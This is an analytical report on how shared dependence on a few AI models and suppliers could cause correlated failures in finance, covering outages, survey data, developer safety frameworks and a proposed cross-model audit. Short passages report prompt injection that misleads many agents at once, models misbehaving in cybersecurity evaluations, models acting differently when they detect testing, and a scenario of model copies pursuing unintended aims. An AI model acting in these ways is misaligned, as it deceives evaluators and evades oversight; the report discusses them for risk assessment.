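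The cause is still in dispute. The exchange that ran the futures market argued that the large sale was a small part of that day's trading. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, and American prosecutors said this contributed to the crash. Automated trading sped up the fall, whatever started it. The programs followed fixed rules and were not AI agents in the modern sense. The pause also shows why it matters that the main simulated markets left out trading halts.

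### A shared supplier fails

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. They caused so much disruption because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that run essential services. A supplier's share of all computers, or of all AI systems, can therefore be a poor guide to the damage its failure would do.

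CrowdStrike's own investigation traced the crash to an ordinary programming error. Part of the software was written to use 21 inputs but received only 20. Earlier tests passed because they allowed any value for the last input, so the program never tried to read it. The July update was the first to require a specific value for that input.

AI did not cause this failure, but the failure is a fairly close analogy for what could happen if many firms depended on one AI supplier, because suppliers of AI models also send changes to all their customers within hours. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, mentioned the case in *Agents of change*, a 2026 speech on AI. She argued that authorities should now consider it more likely that many firms will be disrupted at the same time.

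### Outages and faulty updates of AI models

Widely used AI services have also failed because of their own faults. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models were down or badly impaired for more than four hours because OpenAI had installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems controlling its servers. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the time, but that is an upper limit on how many of its users were affected, since many would not have tried to use it that afternoon.

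A second supplier may help less in an outage than it seems. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the search service Perplexity all had problems on the same morning. The technology site TechCrunch suggested that people locked out of ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, although neither company confirmed this. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of requests and two others handle 20% each. If the largest fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each must handle two and a half times its normal load. A bank that tested its backup on an ordinary day would not discover this problem.

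Users notice an outage at once, but a model that keeps running and gives worse answers is harder to detect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which indicates how many people an update can reach but doesn't measure how many took bad advice.

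Three faults reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) estimates that about 30% of people who used its programming tool, Claude Code, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, this misrouting affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines, so engineers took weeks to find them all.

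None of these failures set off a financial crisis. They show that one company's mistake can change the answers many organisations receive, but they don't show how much harm would follow if banks relied on those answers for urgent decisions.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI can also expose a weakness in other technology that many organisations share. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

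Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. Attackers with AI tools might have been able to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

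In this near miss, AI sped up the discovery of the flaws but did not create them or the world's dependence on PHP. The same audits could make the internet safer, since criminals might otherwise have found the flaws first. The outcome depends largely on how quickly organisations can repair their systems after a discovery. Breeden points out that attackers can study a published fix to work out the flaw behind it, while a hurried fix can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's update did.

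### A crowded bet on AI shares

In the summer of 2026, investors who had crowded into AI shares rushed to sell them. The index provider MSCI reports in *Markets in Focus* (2026) that its index of AI hardware companies rose about 106% between the start of the year and 22 June, then fell around 20% in five weeks. Shares in companies that build and equip data centres rose 92% and then lost about 15%. Software shares, which had lagged, gained 11% during the same five weeks.

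The hedge fund Situational Awareness had bought large amounts of the falling shares with borrowed money. As the shares lost value, its lenders demanded more cash or collateral (margin calls). According to Axios' *How AI explains recent stock market weirdness*, the fund could meet these demands only by selling more shares, which made the fall worse. It eventually sold a large part of its share portfolio to Citadel, a much bigger investment firm.

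Margin calls can lead to repeated sales. Suppose a fund owns $200 of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, and its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 40% of the portfolio. If prices fall by 20%, the shares are worth $160 and the fund's own money has shrunk to $60, or 37.5%. To get back to 40%, the fund must sell $10 of shares and use the proceeds to repay debt. If prices then fall by another 10%, half the first percentage drop, it must sell $22.50 more, which is over twice the first sale.

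The trading firm Jane Street, an investor in Situational Awareness, lost roughly $15 billion in July, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Bad bets on Asian shares also contributed, and the report doesn't separate those losses from losses on Situational Awareness. Jane Street could absorb the total because it had earned more than $40 billion from trading by mid-August.

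The accounts differ on how much of the market's fall to blame on the fund. Doherty and colleagues write that its troubles dragged down share prices, whereas Axios first points to new Chinese AI models, which made investors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI could withstand cheaper competition. Rising oil prices and bond yields added to the pressure. MSCI dates the start of the fall to late June, before the fund's margin calls in July. This fits Axios's account better, with the fund making an existing fall worse.

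The sell-off is evidence of crowding among human investors who were betting on AI, rather than of herding by AI. It mainly followed an old pattern, in which people buy the same popular shares, some of them with borrowed money, and then have to sell together. Some of the selling was probably automated, since MSCI cites a Reuters report that the sell-off had also hurt quantitative funds, but none of these accounts suggests that AI agents chose the trades.

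As in August 2007, a supervisor who watched only the market index would have missed much of the trouble. Axios reports that a measure of expected swings in individual shares rose above 50 in July, compared with an average of about 32 over the previous decade, while the equivalent measure for the S&P 500 hardly moved.

MSCI also publishes a measure of crowding. At the end of June, it stood 1.5 standard deviations above normal for shares that tend to exaggerate market movements. If the readings follow a bell curve, one this high or higher should occur about one month in 15. Crises are much rarer, so the reading justified a closer look but was not a clear warning. MSCI concludes that investors need to distinguish between AI companies, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells indexes that divide those companies into narrower groups.

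The Bank of England judged in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that weaknesses such as hedge fund borrowing had amplified some market movements since July, but that little of the trouble had spread between markets. Citadel helped limit the damage in July by stepping in as a large buyer, but a buyer of that size may not be willing to do so in a panic.

### What financial firms use AI to do

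AI agents could cause a similar rush to sell only if firms let them make important decisions. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, asked firms about this in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the detailed questions, including those about agents.

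Firms could report more than one kind of agent:

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions made by people | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for some steps | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy and little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of respondents used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers. More respondents used agents to communicate with customers (16%, or 34% including those that planned to).

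Other evidence supports this. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) likewise describes autonomous trading as limited. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the *Financial Times* reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which looks beyond Britain, lists process automation and data visualisation as the most common uses, and four of the top five are back-office tasks.

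A crash caused by AI agents trading with one another therefore looks unlikely at present, at least in Britain. However, the British survey counts each firm equally, even though fully autonomous agents at two of the largest banks would matter far more to the financial system than at two small firms. The answers are also self-reported, and firms that chose to take part may differ from those that did not.

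Human approval is also a weaker safeguard against correlated behaviour than against individual mistakes. Suppose 100 banks receive the same wrong advice from the same model, and the person who must approve it at each bank has a one in five chance of rejecting it. About 80 banks will still make the same mistake. Staff who reviewed each decision with independent information would reduce that number, but staff who relied on a summary by the same model might not.

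The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The new 2% figure is a share of firms, and one firm can have hundreds of uses, so the two figures cannot show a trend.

The kind of AI that firms use has changed. In 2024, foundation models accounted for 17% of reported uses. The most common type, at 32%, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and which a bank can train on its own records. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The categories are not identical, but the shift is too large for that difference to explain all of it, so more firms are probably using models that someone else trained on much the same data.

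### How concentrated the suppliers are

British firms also buy more of their AI from outside, especially for important tasks. The following figures come from successive Bank of England and FCA surveys, as reported by DIGIT and Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. "High-materiality" systems are those firms consider especially important to their business or customers.

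| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from outside suppliers | – | 35% | 53% |

Different firms took part each time, so the trends are approximate. Changes at a few large companies could also move the totals considerably, because ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems reported in 2026.

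High-materiality systems fell from 16% of the total in 2024 to about 7% in 2026, although their number grew. Combining these figures with those in the table shows that, in 2024, systems from outside suppliers were about as likely to be highly material as those that firms had built themselves. By 2026, roughly 9.5% of supplier systems were highly material, compared with roughly 5.4% of in-house systems. Firms have added many minor uses of AI, but they increasingly depend on suppliers for their most important uses.

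They also know less about these systems. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for their own systems. About 81% of them relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. If many banks accept the same supplier's assurance, they may all overlook the same weakness, as investors did before 2008 when they relied on the same credit ratings.

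Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. For AI models, the top three suppliers accounted for 44% of those named in the 2024 survey, up from 18% two years earlier. Both percentages are based on counts of names or relationships, so a contract for a bank's payment system can count the same as one for a tool that summarises meetings.

Such counts can also miss indirect dependence, since products from different suppliers may run on the same foundation model. They can overstate shared dependence too, since two banks that name the same cloud company may use separate data centres and different software.

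The UK Treasury has designated Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as critical to the financial system. British regulators were due to start overseeing these companies' services to the financial sector in July 2026. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warned that when the same suppliers serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system." The Treasury has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks may use their models through a designated cloud company.

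The European Central Bank (ECB) reached similar conclusions in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, published on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the ECB found that institutions that depend on the same technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. For example, if one bank used a model to detect fraud and another used the same model to assess loans, an outage would interrupt both.

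The ECB also looked beyond financial firms. About 20% of businesses in the European Union used AI in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. A bank with no AI of its own could still lose money if its borrowers depended on a failing AI supplier, or if cheaper AI ruined their business. The ECB found exposure to AI mainly in information technology and finance, but its indicator does not measure how large the resulting losses might be.

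### What supervisors do not collect

Financial authorities know more about whether firms use AI than about whether those firms' AI systems behave alike. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority collected data on AI use, mostly through questionnaires. Only a few gathered information on whether AI was making market movements more correlated, and some of those simply asked firms how worried they were about it.

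Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often. A supplier can replace a model several times between annual surveys, so a list of the models in use may be out of date before anyone publishes it. The trade body techUK has asked technology companies to be more open about changes to their models and plans to withdraw old ones, which suggests customers don't always have this information.

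When firms buy a model and adapt it, some report it in the survey as a supplier's model and others as their own. If ten banks adapt the same foundation model and half of them call it internal, the survey will show only five relying on an outside supplier, although all ten share whatever faults the original model has.

None of the surveys records which model and version contributed to each important decision, what data and instructions it received, or whether a person changed the result. The European Union's rules for financial markets require investment firms to report which algorithm made a trading decision, but each firm chooses its own identification code for the algorithm, so two firms can report different codes for programs built on the same model.

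Collecting so much detail would be expensive. Authorities told the FSB that they already struggled with the cost of surveys, and one attributed a very high response rate to simple questions. Many AI suppliers are outside financial regulators' legal authority. Several authorities also prefer rules that treat all technologies alike, partly because special rules for AI could soon be out of date. A reasonable compromise might be to require detailed records only for decisions that could move markets or interrupt essential services, and to have firms hand them over only when a supervisor asks.

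The lack of data limits how reassuring the calm so far should be. Insurance Journal quotes the FSB's finding of "little empirical evidence that AI-driven market correlations affect market outcomes." If there were a 50% chance that such an effect existed, and current data would reveal it only 20% of the time if it did, finding nothing would lower that chance only to about 44%. With data that would reveal it 90% of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 9%.

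The firms' caution about autonomous trading is therefore stronger evidence of low risk today than the absence of observed correlations, though that caution may not last. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that AI agents still had a limited role in the most important financial functions. But Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The committee also warned that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended.

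After the Flash Crash, American regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of an afternoon's trading, even though they had records of who had traded, when and at what price. If AI agents contributed to a similar crash, similar records would show which firms had sold together, but not whether they had all relied on the same model.

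## What evaluations of AI models test and leave out

Market records may not show which firms rely on the same model, but developers test their most capable models before release and publish much of what they find. These tests could in principle reveal a fault that many users would share. However, developers test each model by itself, and mostly for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

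### From a danger to a release decision

The procedure in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is fairly typical. Staff choose a danger, such as cyberattacks, and work out how a model could contribute to severe harm. They then define a "critical capability level", the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. For cyberattacks, a model reaches this level if it helps attackers enough to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI.

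Next, they build tasks from these scenarios and test the model on them with tools and computing power that real users could add. A model that fails a task may pass it with the right tools, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Google compares the results with an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, Google analyzes it more closely. If the model has reached the critical level, staff add safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google releases the model to the public only if an internal governance body agrees.

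Developers sometimes release a model with extra safeguards or only to certain users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty". It released Fable to everyone with extra safeguards and gave Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted users. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders first, according to Riley's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026).

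Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and so do the November versions described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A survey that counted product names would therefore count each pair as two models, even though both products have the same possible faults apart from any in their safeguards.

Companies differ in how firmly they commit to acting on evaluation results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers' policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company reasons that if one developer paused while others continued,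 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

These tests can also miss problems within a single model. After its models misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved without breaking the rules.

### The dangers on each developer's list

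The three companies' lists are similar. The table combines their frameworks with the topics of two recent test reports: Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and the system card for the newest Claude models, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Danger | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds for known and for new weapons | Threshold, also covers nuclear and radiological | Three tiers, also covers nuclear and radiological |
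| Cyberattacks | Tested, but without a threshold in its main policy | Threshold | Three tiers |
| Harmful manipulation | Tests on influence campaigns | Exploratory threshold | Exploratory, mainly monitoring after release |
| Models that evade human control | Threshold | Threshold | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Two thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Many users' models failing together | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

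Some of the companies' definitions are broad enough to cover the last row. Anthropic counts "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as a catastrophic risk, which would include a severe enough financial collapse, but none of its thresholds concerns one. Google mentions "structural risks" that could grow as AI speeds up AI research, but sets no separate threshold for them.

OpenAI looks for risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident". Suppose 200 firms each lose $10 million because the same model gave them the same bad advice. The $2 billion total is twice the threshold if the losses count as one incident, but each loss is 1% of it if they count separately. OpenAI could count them either way, because the figures are examples within a broader definition. But a tester looking for single disasters might not think to add up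 small losses.

Developers consider other companies' models when they judge how much risk a release would add. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from four models gains little from a fifth. But it can understate the risk of shared failures. If four of five banks use models with the same flaw and the fifth adopts a similar one, no bank is left to operate normally when the flaw causes a failure.

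Unlike other thresholds, those for automated AI research do not depend only on a model's test scores. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. Google uses records of its own progress as well as tests. Developers could similarly monitor shared failures by tracking how often one fault causes errors for many customers.

### European law and the International AI Safety Report

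The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches many users or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the firms that build on the model and use it.

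A fault in a foundation model that disrupted hundreds of banks would meet most of this definition, but it is unclear whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Arguably it is, because banks hand over important work only to models that are good enough to do it. But a cheap, older model could do just as much damage if enough banks used it, which suggests that the danger comes from shared use. The definition is even harder to apply when two companies' models make the same mistake, because the Act gives each provider duties for its own models.

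When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act, it presumes that the model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This measures one model's reach, but the Commission would need other information to know how many of those businesses depend on it for the same decision.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks from their models, including risks to critical sectors and economic security. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of business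 users and interactions with other AI systems.

Under the Code, a provider can assess failures shared across its users, and arguably should if it considers them a serious risk. But shared failure is not one of the four compulsory risks, and the Code does not require a provider to calculate how often its model fails together with a rival's. OpenAI's governance framework, which it uses as its public summary under the Code, covers only those four risks.

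The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has moved away from the subject of shared failure. The January 2025 edition had a section on market concentration and single points of failure, which described how a fault in a widely used model could disrupt many organisations at once. The 2026 edition is narrower and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapter on systemic risks deals with jobs and human autonomy, and it treats failures of AI agents mainly as a reliability problem. A narrower report can examine each subject more closely, but a government that used its headings as a checklist would no longer find shared failure among them.

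### What one model's results leave out

Researchers have found that different models' errors are substantially correlated, but nobody can calculate these correlations from system cards. Each developer chooses many of its own tasks and usually publishes total scores without the model's answers to individual questions.

System cards also leave out how much each model is used, although this affects how much protection variety gives. The earlier formula for averaging forecasts gave every forecaster equal weight. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the models' shares of use, the variance of the average error becomes:

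σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)(w₁² + w₂² + …)]

Suppose ten models make independent errors, so ρ is 0, but one of them handles 82% of decisions and the others 2% each. The squared shares add up to 0.676, so the ten models give no more protection than about 1.5 equally used ones (1/0.676).

Developers stress-test their models, for instance by trying to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. They also test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Mowshowitz lists this among the subjects of the latest Claude system card. The hidden text resembles the false comments that misled every agent in the simulated market. A developer may find that its agent follows such text in only 1% of attempts, but if the same text also works on other companies' agents, one attacker could manipulate many of them at once.

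Tests with fixed tasks also leave out agents' reactions to one another, which researchers have had to study in simulated markets.

### Testing agents as a group

Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, have studied how a company can assess the risks of agents that work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, begin from the principle that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe a company whose hiring agent must coordinate with an IT agent that grants access to computers and a finance agent that sets up payroll. In such a company, their six kinds of failure might look like this:

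| Failure | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Cascading errors | The hiring agent records the wrong job title, so the new employee gets the wrong access and the wrong salary |
| Failed communication | Two agents keep asking each other to confirm a start date |
| Monoculture collapse | All three agents misread an unusual contract because they run on similar models |
| Conformity bias | The finance agent has reason to doubt a salary but accepts it because the others did |
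| Wrong assumptions about other agents | The IT agent relies on the finance agent to cancel an account, but the finance agent never received the request |
| Conflicting goals | The hiring agent rushes to fill posts, and the IT agent cuts security checks to keep up |

Monoculture collapse is a form of correlated behaviour, while conformity bias is closer to herding.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simulations and then exposing the system to real work in stages, with more at stake each time. They also recommend that the company study records of real use, compare the results with a suitable baseline, and have people try to make the system fail. They think practitioners need several kinds of evidence because scientists understand these models too poorly for any single test to be enough.

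Reid and colleagues' methods are for a company that controls all the agents involved and can change one agent's model and run the same case again. Nobody has that control over the agents of competing banks. They deliberately leave out open markets. They also leave out how to judge the severity of a failure, because it depends so much on what a company uses the agents for.

### A population-level audit

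An audit of the models that many separate organisations use could adapt these methods in four steps.

Auditors would first choose one kind of decision, such as whether a bank should withdraw its money from another bank, and find out which models firms use for it. They should select models by use, because the most capable or best-known ones may not be the most important. They would also need to record each model's version, instructions and tools, and group products such as Fable and Mythos that share an underlying model.

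They would then give every model the same cases, once in normal conditions and once under stress. The stressed version might add a sharp fall in prices or a false report that a bank is failing. Each model should answer several times, because its answers can vary. Some cases should also give each model different private information, since real banks don't all see the same data. Identical inputs could make the models look more alike than they are.

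The third step is to separate justified agreement from shared error. If every model withdraws money from an insolvent bank, their agreement is justified. Auditors can write the bank's accounts themselves so that they know whether it is solvent. Knowing this is not enough when the right decision depends on what other banks do, because withdrawing from a solvent bank can be sensible during a run. In that case, auditors can change one detail, such as adding a false report, and measure the effect. If 10% of decisions are to withdraw before the report is added and 70% are afterwards, the report raised withdrawals by 60 percentage points.

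Finally, they would weight the errors by use:

L = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Here w is a model's share of decisions, e is 1 if the model is wrong in a given case and 0 if it is right, and L is the share of all decisions that are wrong in that case. Suppose three models handle 50%, 30% and 20% of decisions, and each is wrong in 20 of 100 stressed cases.

| | All wrong in the same 20 cases | Each wrong in a different 20 cases |
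|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Average share of decisions that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Cases in which more than half of decisions are wrong | 20 of 100 | None |

Three separate evaluations would give the same results in both columns. Auditors could also weight decisions by the money involved, since a mistake at one very large bank may matter more than the same mistake at fifty small ones.

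This procedure measures the models' first responses. To study what happens next, auditors would have to turn the decisions into price changes or withdrawals, show the models the results and ask them to decide again. They would also have to guess how strongly prices react, as in the simulated markets.

The computing would be fairly cheap. Testing 20 models five times on each of two versions of 500 cases takes 100,000 runs. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. At those prices, a run with 5,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs 8 cents, and the whole audit would cost about $8,000, or $800,000 if agents needed a hundred times as much text. Realistic cases and reliable figures on use would probably be harder to get.

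An audit of 500 cases could still miss rare failures. Even if the models never failed together in the audit, they might do so in up to about 0.6% of similar cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. If several models recognised the same audit, they might all behave well in it and give false reassurance, which is another reason to check the results against records of real use.

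### Who could run the audit

Developers can reasonably argue that they cannot do this alone. They can't access rivals' unreleased models, and they often don't know what documents, instructions and human checks their customers add. Contracts and privacy rules may stop them from finding out. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. Its preferred solution is for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

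The case is weaker for models that are already public. Academic researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of them, and Google considers rivals' public models when it assesses the risk of misuse. A developer could run a shared set of test cases on its own models, publish the individual answers and report roughly how much use each version gets, without seeing other developers' secrets.

| Possible auditor | What it has | What it lacks |
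|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access to its own models and records of their use | Rivals' unreleased models and customers' full systems |
| Bank | Its own data, instructions and decisions | Other banks' systems |
| Academic researchers | Access to public models | Shares of use and firms' private instructions |
| Financial supervisor | The power to question banks across the market | Authority over many AI suppliers |
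| European Commission | The power to evaluate general-purpose models | Detailed records of how banks use them |

A joint arrangement is probably the most workable. Financial supervisors could collect the shares of use and help write the cases, while a technical body, such as a government AI institute, could run the models.

Outside reviewers could also help. Under Anthropic's rules, external reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and are asked to publish comments within 30 days. If the same reviewers examined several developers' reports, they could compare the models' weaknesses. But Anthropic requires this review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has reached the company's automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves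 out important information.

Auditors would have to be careful about what they published. A list of the inputs that mislead most models would help attackers, and a public ranking could lead every bank to buy the top-ranked model. The auditors could instead tell each bank privately how often its model makes the same mistakes as the models most other banks use.

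## What current foresight exercises on AI can and cannot detect

Audits can test only existing AI models. To look further ahead, researchers and governments use expert panels, written scenarios, AI forecasters and system-wide exercises. Several of these efforts identify the risk that many firms' AI systems will fail together, and some trace how the failure could spread. Estimates of the likelihood or cost of such a failure are much harder to find.

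### Expert panels and written scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that regularly questions AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and skilled forecasters. Its early questions covered subjects such as AI test scores, electricity use and the share of working hours in which people use AI. The answers show how fast experts expect AI to improve and spread, but not how much its users will depend on the same models. A forecast that AI will assist with 20% of working hours could be correct whether everyone used one model or chose among fifty.

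A panel could ask about joint failure directly, for instance whether a fault in one AI model will stop payments at ten or more banks for at least an hour before 2029. To settle this, the organisers would need to know which model each bank had used, and supervisors rarely collect that information. It is much easier to ask about a test score that anyone can look up. Joint failures may also be too rare to show which forecasters are good at predicting them.

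Scenario writers have more freedom because nobody has to score their stories. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI systems gradually take over its research. It includes one kind of joint failure, in which many copies of a model work together towards aims that the company did not intend. Another kind would occur if a hundred banks made the same mistake because they bought the same model. That model would not need hidden aims, and might not be very advanced.

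The UK Government Office for Science has written five scenarios for AI in 2030, which differ partly in who owns and controls the leading systems. Such scenarios can include dependence on a few suppliers without covering what happens when one of them makes a mistake.

Financial authorities have asked more specific questions. In the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents to the Bank of England's survey of systemic risks put cyberattacks among their top five risks to the UK financial system, and 26% ranked them first. They answered before developers announced their powerful new models that spring. Like the World Economic Forum's ranking of asset prices in 2007, the survey identifies a serious danger but not which firms would fail together or how much they would lose.

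In July 2026 the Bank published three scenarios for how AI could affect cybersecurity. In the most favourable one, defenders fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, although the constant repairs cause some outages. In the worst, attackers gain access to much more capable models and exploit similar flaws at many firms at once.

The middle scenario is the most relevant to shared failure. In it, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack on a smaller supplier that many of them use disrupts several at once. The supplier could cause the same disruption by shutting down its service as a precaution. The PHP flaws that became known three months later followed a similar but milder pattern.

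The Bank therefore identified a shared weakness and described how trouble could spread from it. But its account of the three scenarios includes no probabilities or losses, and a bank deciding how much to spend on a second supplier would need at least rough estimates of both. The scenarios also concern attacks and outages, so they leave out AI models that keep running but give many firms the same bad advice.

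### Forecasts by AI models

AI systems now predict events about as well as skilled people, at least when the question has a clear answer. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on May to August questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

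An authority could use AI models to produce thousands of reasonable forecasts cheaply. But somebody would still have to think of the questions, and asking several models may add little to asking one.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this with 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus settled between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read a question with some background and gave a probability. Spiro calculated the error by subtracting the result (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast, so a 70% forecast for something that did not happen has an error of 0.7.

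The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. By the formula for averaging correlated forecasts, the three models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. Averaging their forecasts would cut the error variance by about 15%, and averaging any number of models with similarly correlated errors could not cut it by more than 23%.

These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared flaw than they appear, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters each tossed their own coin to answer every question with either 40% or 60%, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts were independent. Both forecasts would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

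Much of the 0.77 correlation could therefore come from the difficulty of predicting the future. Averaging across more models still does not remove uncertainty that they all face. But we cannot tell from the correlation alone how much of the error a better or more varied set of models would avoid.

The direction of the errors is better evidence that the models shared a flaw:

| Forecaster | Average overestimate of "yes" | Brier score (lower is better) |
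|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 percentage points | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet | 7 percentage points | 0.161 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 percentage points | 0.182 |
| Metaculus community | – | 0.084 |

All three models overestimated how likely events were, so an average of their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high. The Metaculus community forecast, which combines many people's forecasts, scored much better, which shows that some of the models' errors were avoidable. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people on Metaculus could follow the news while the models were given only the background text.

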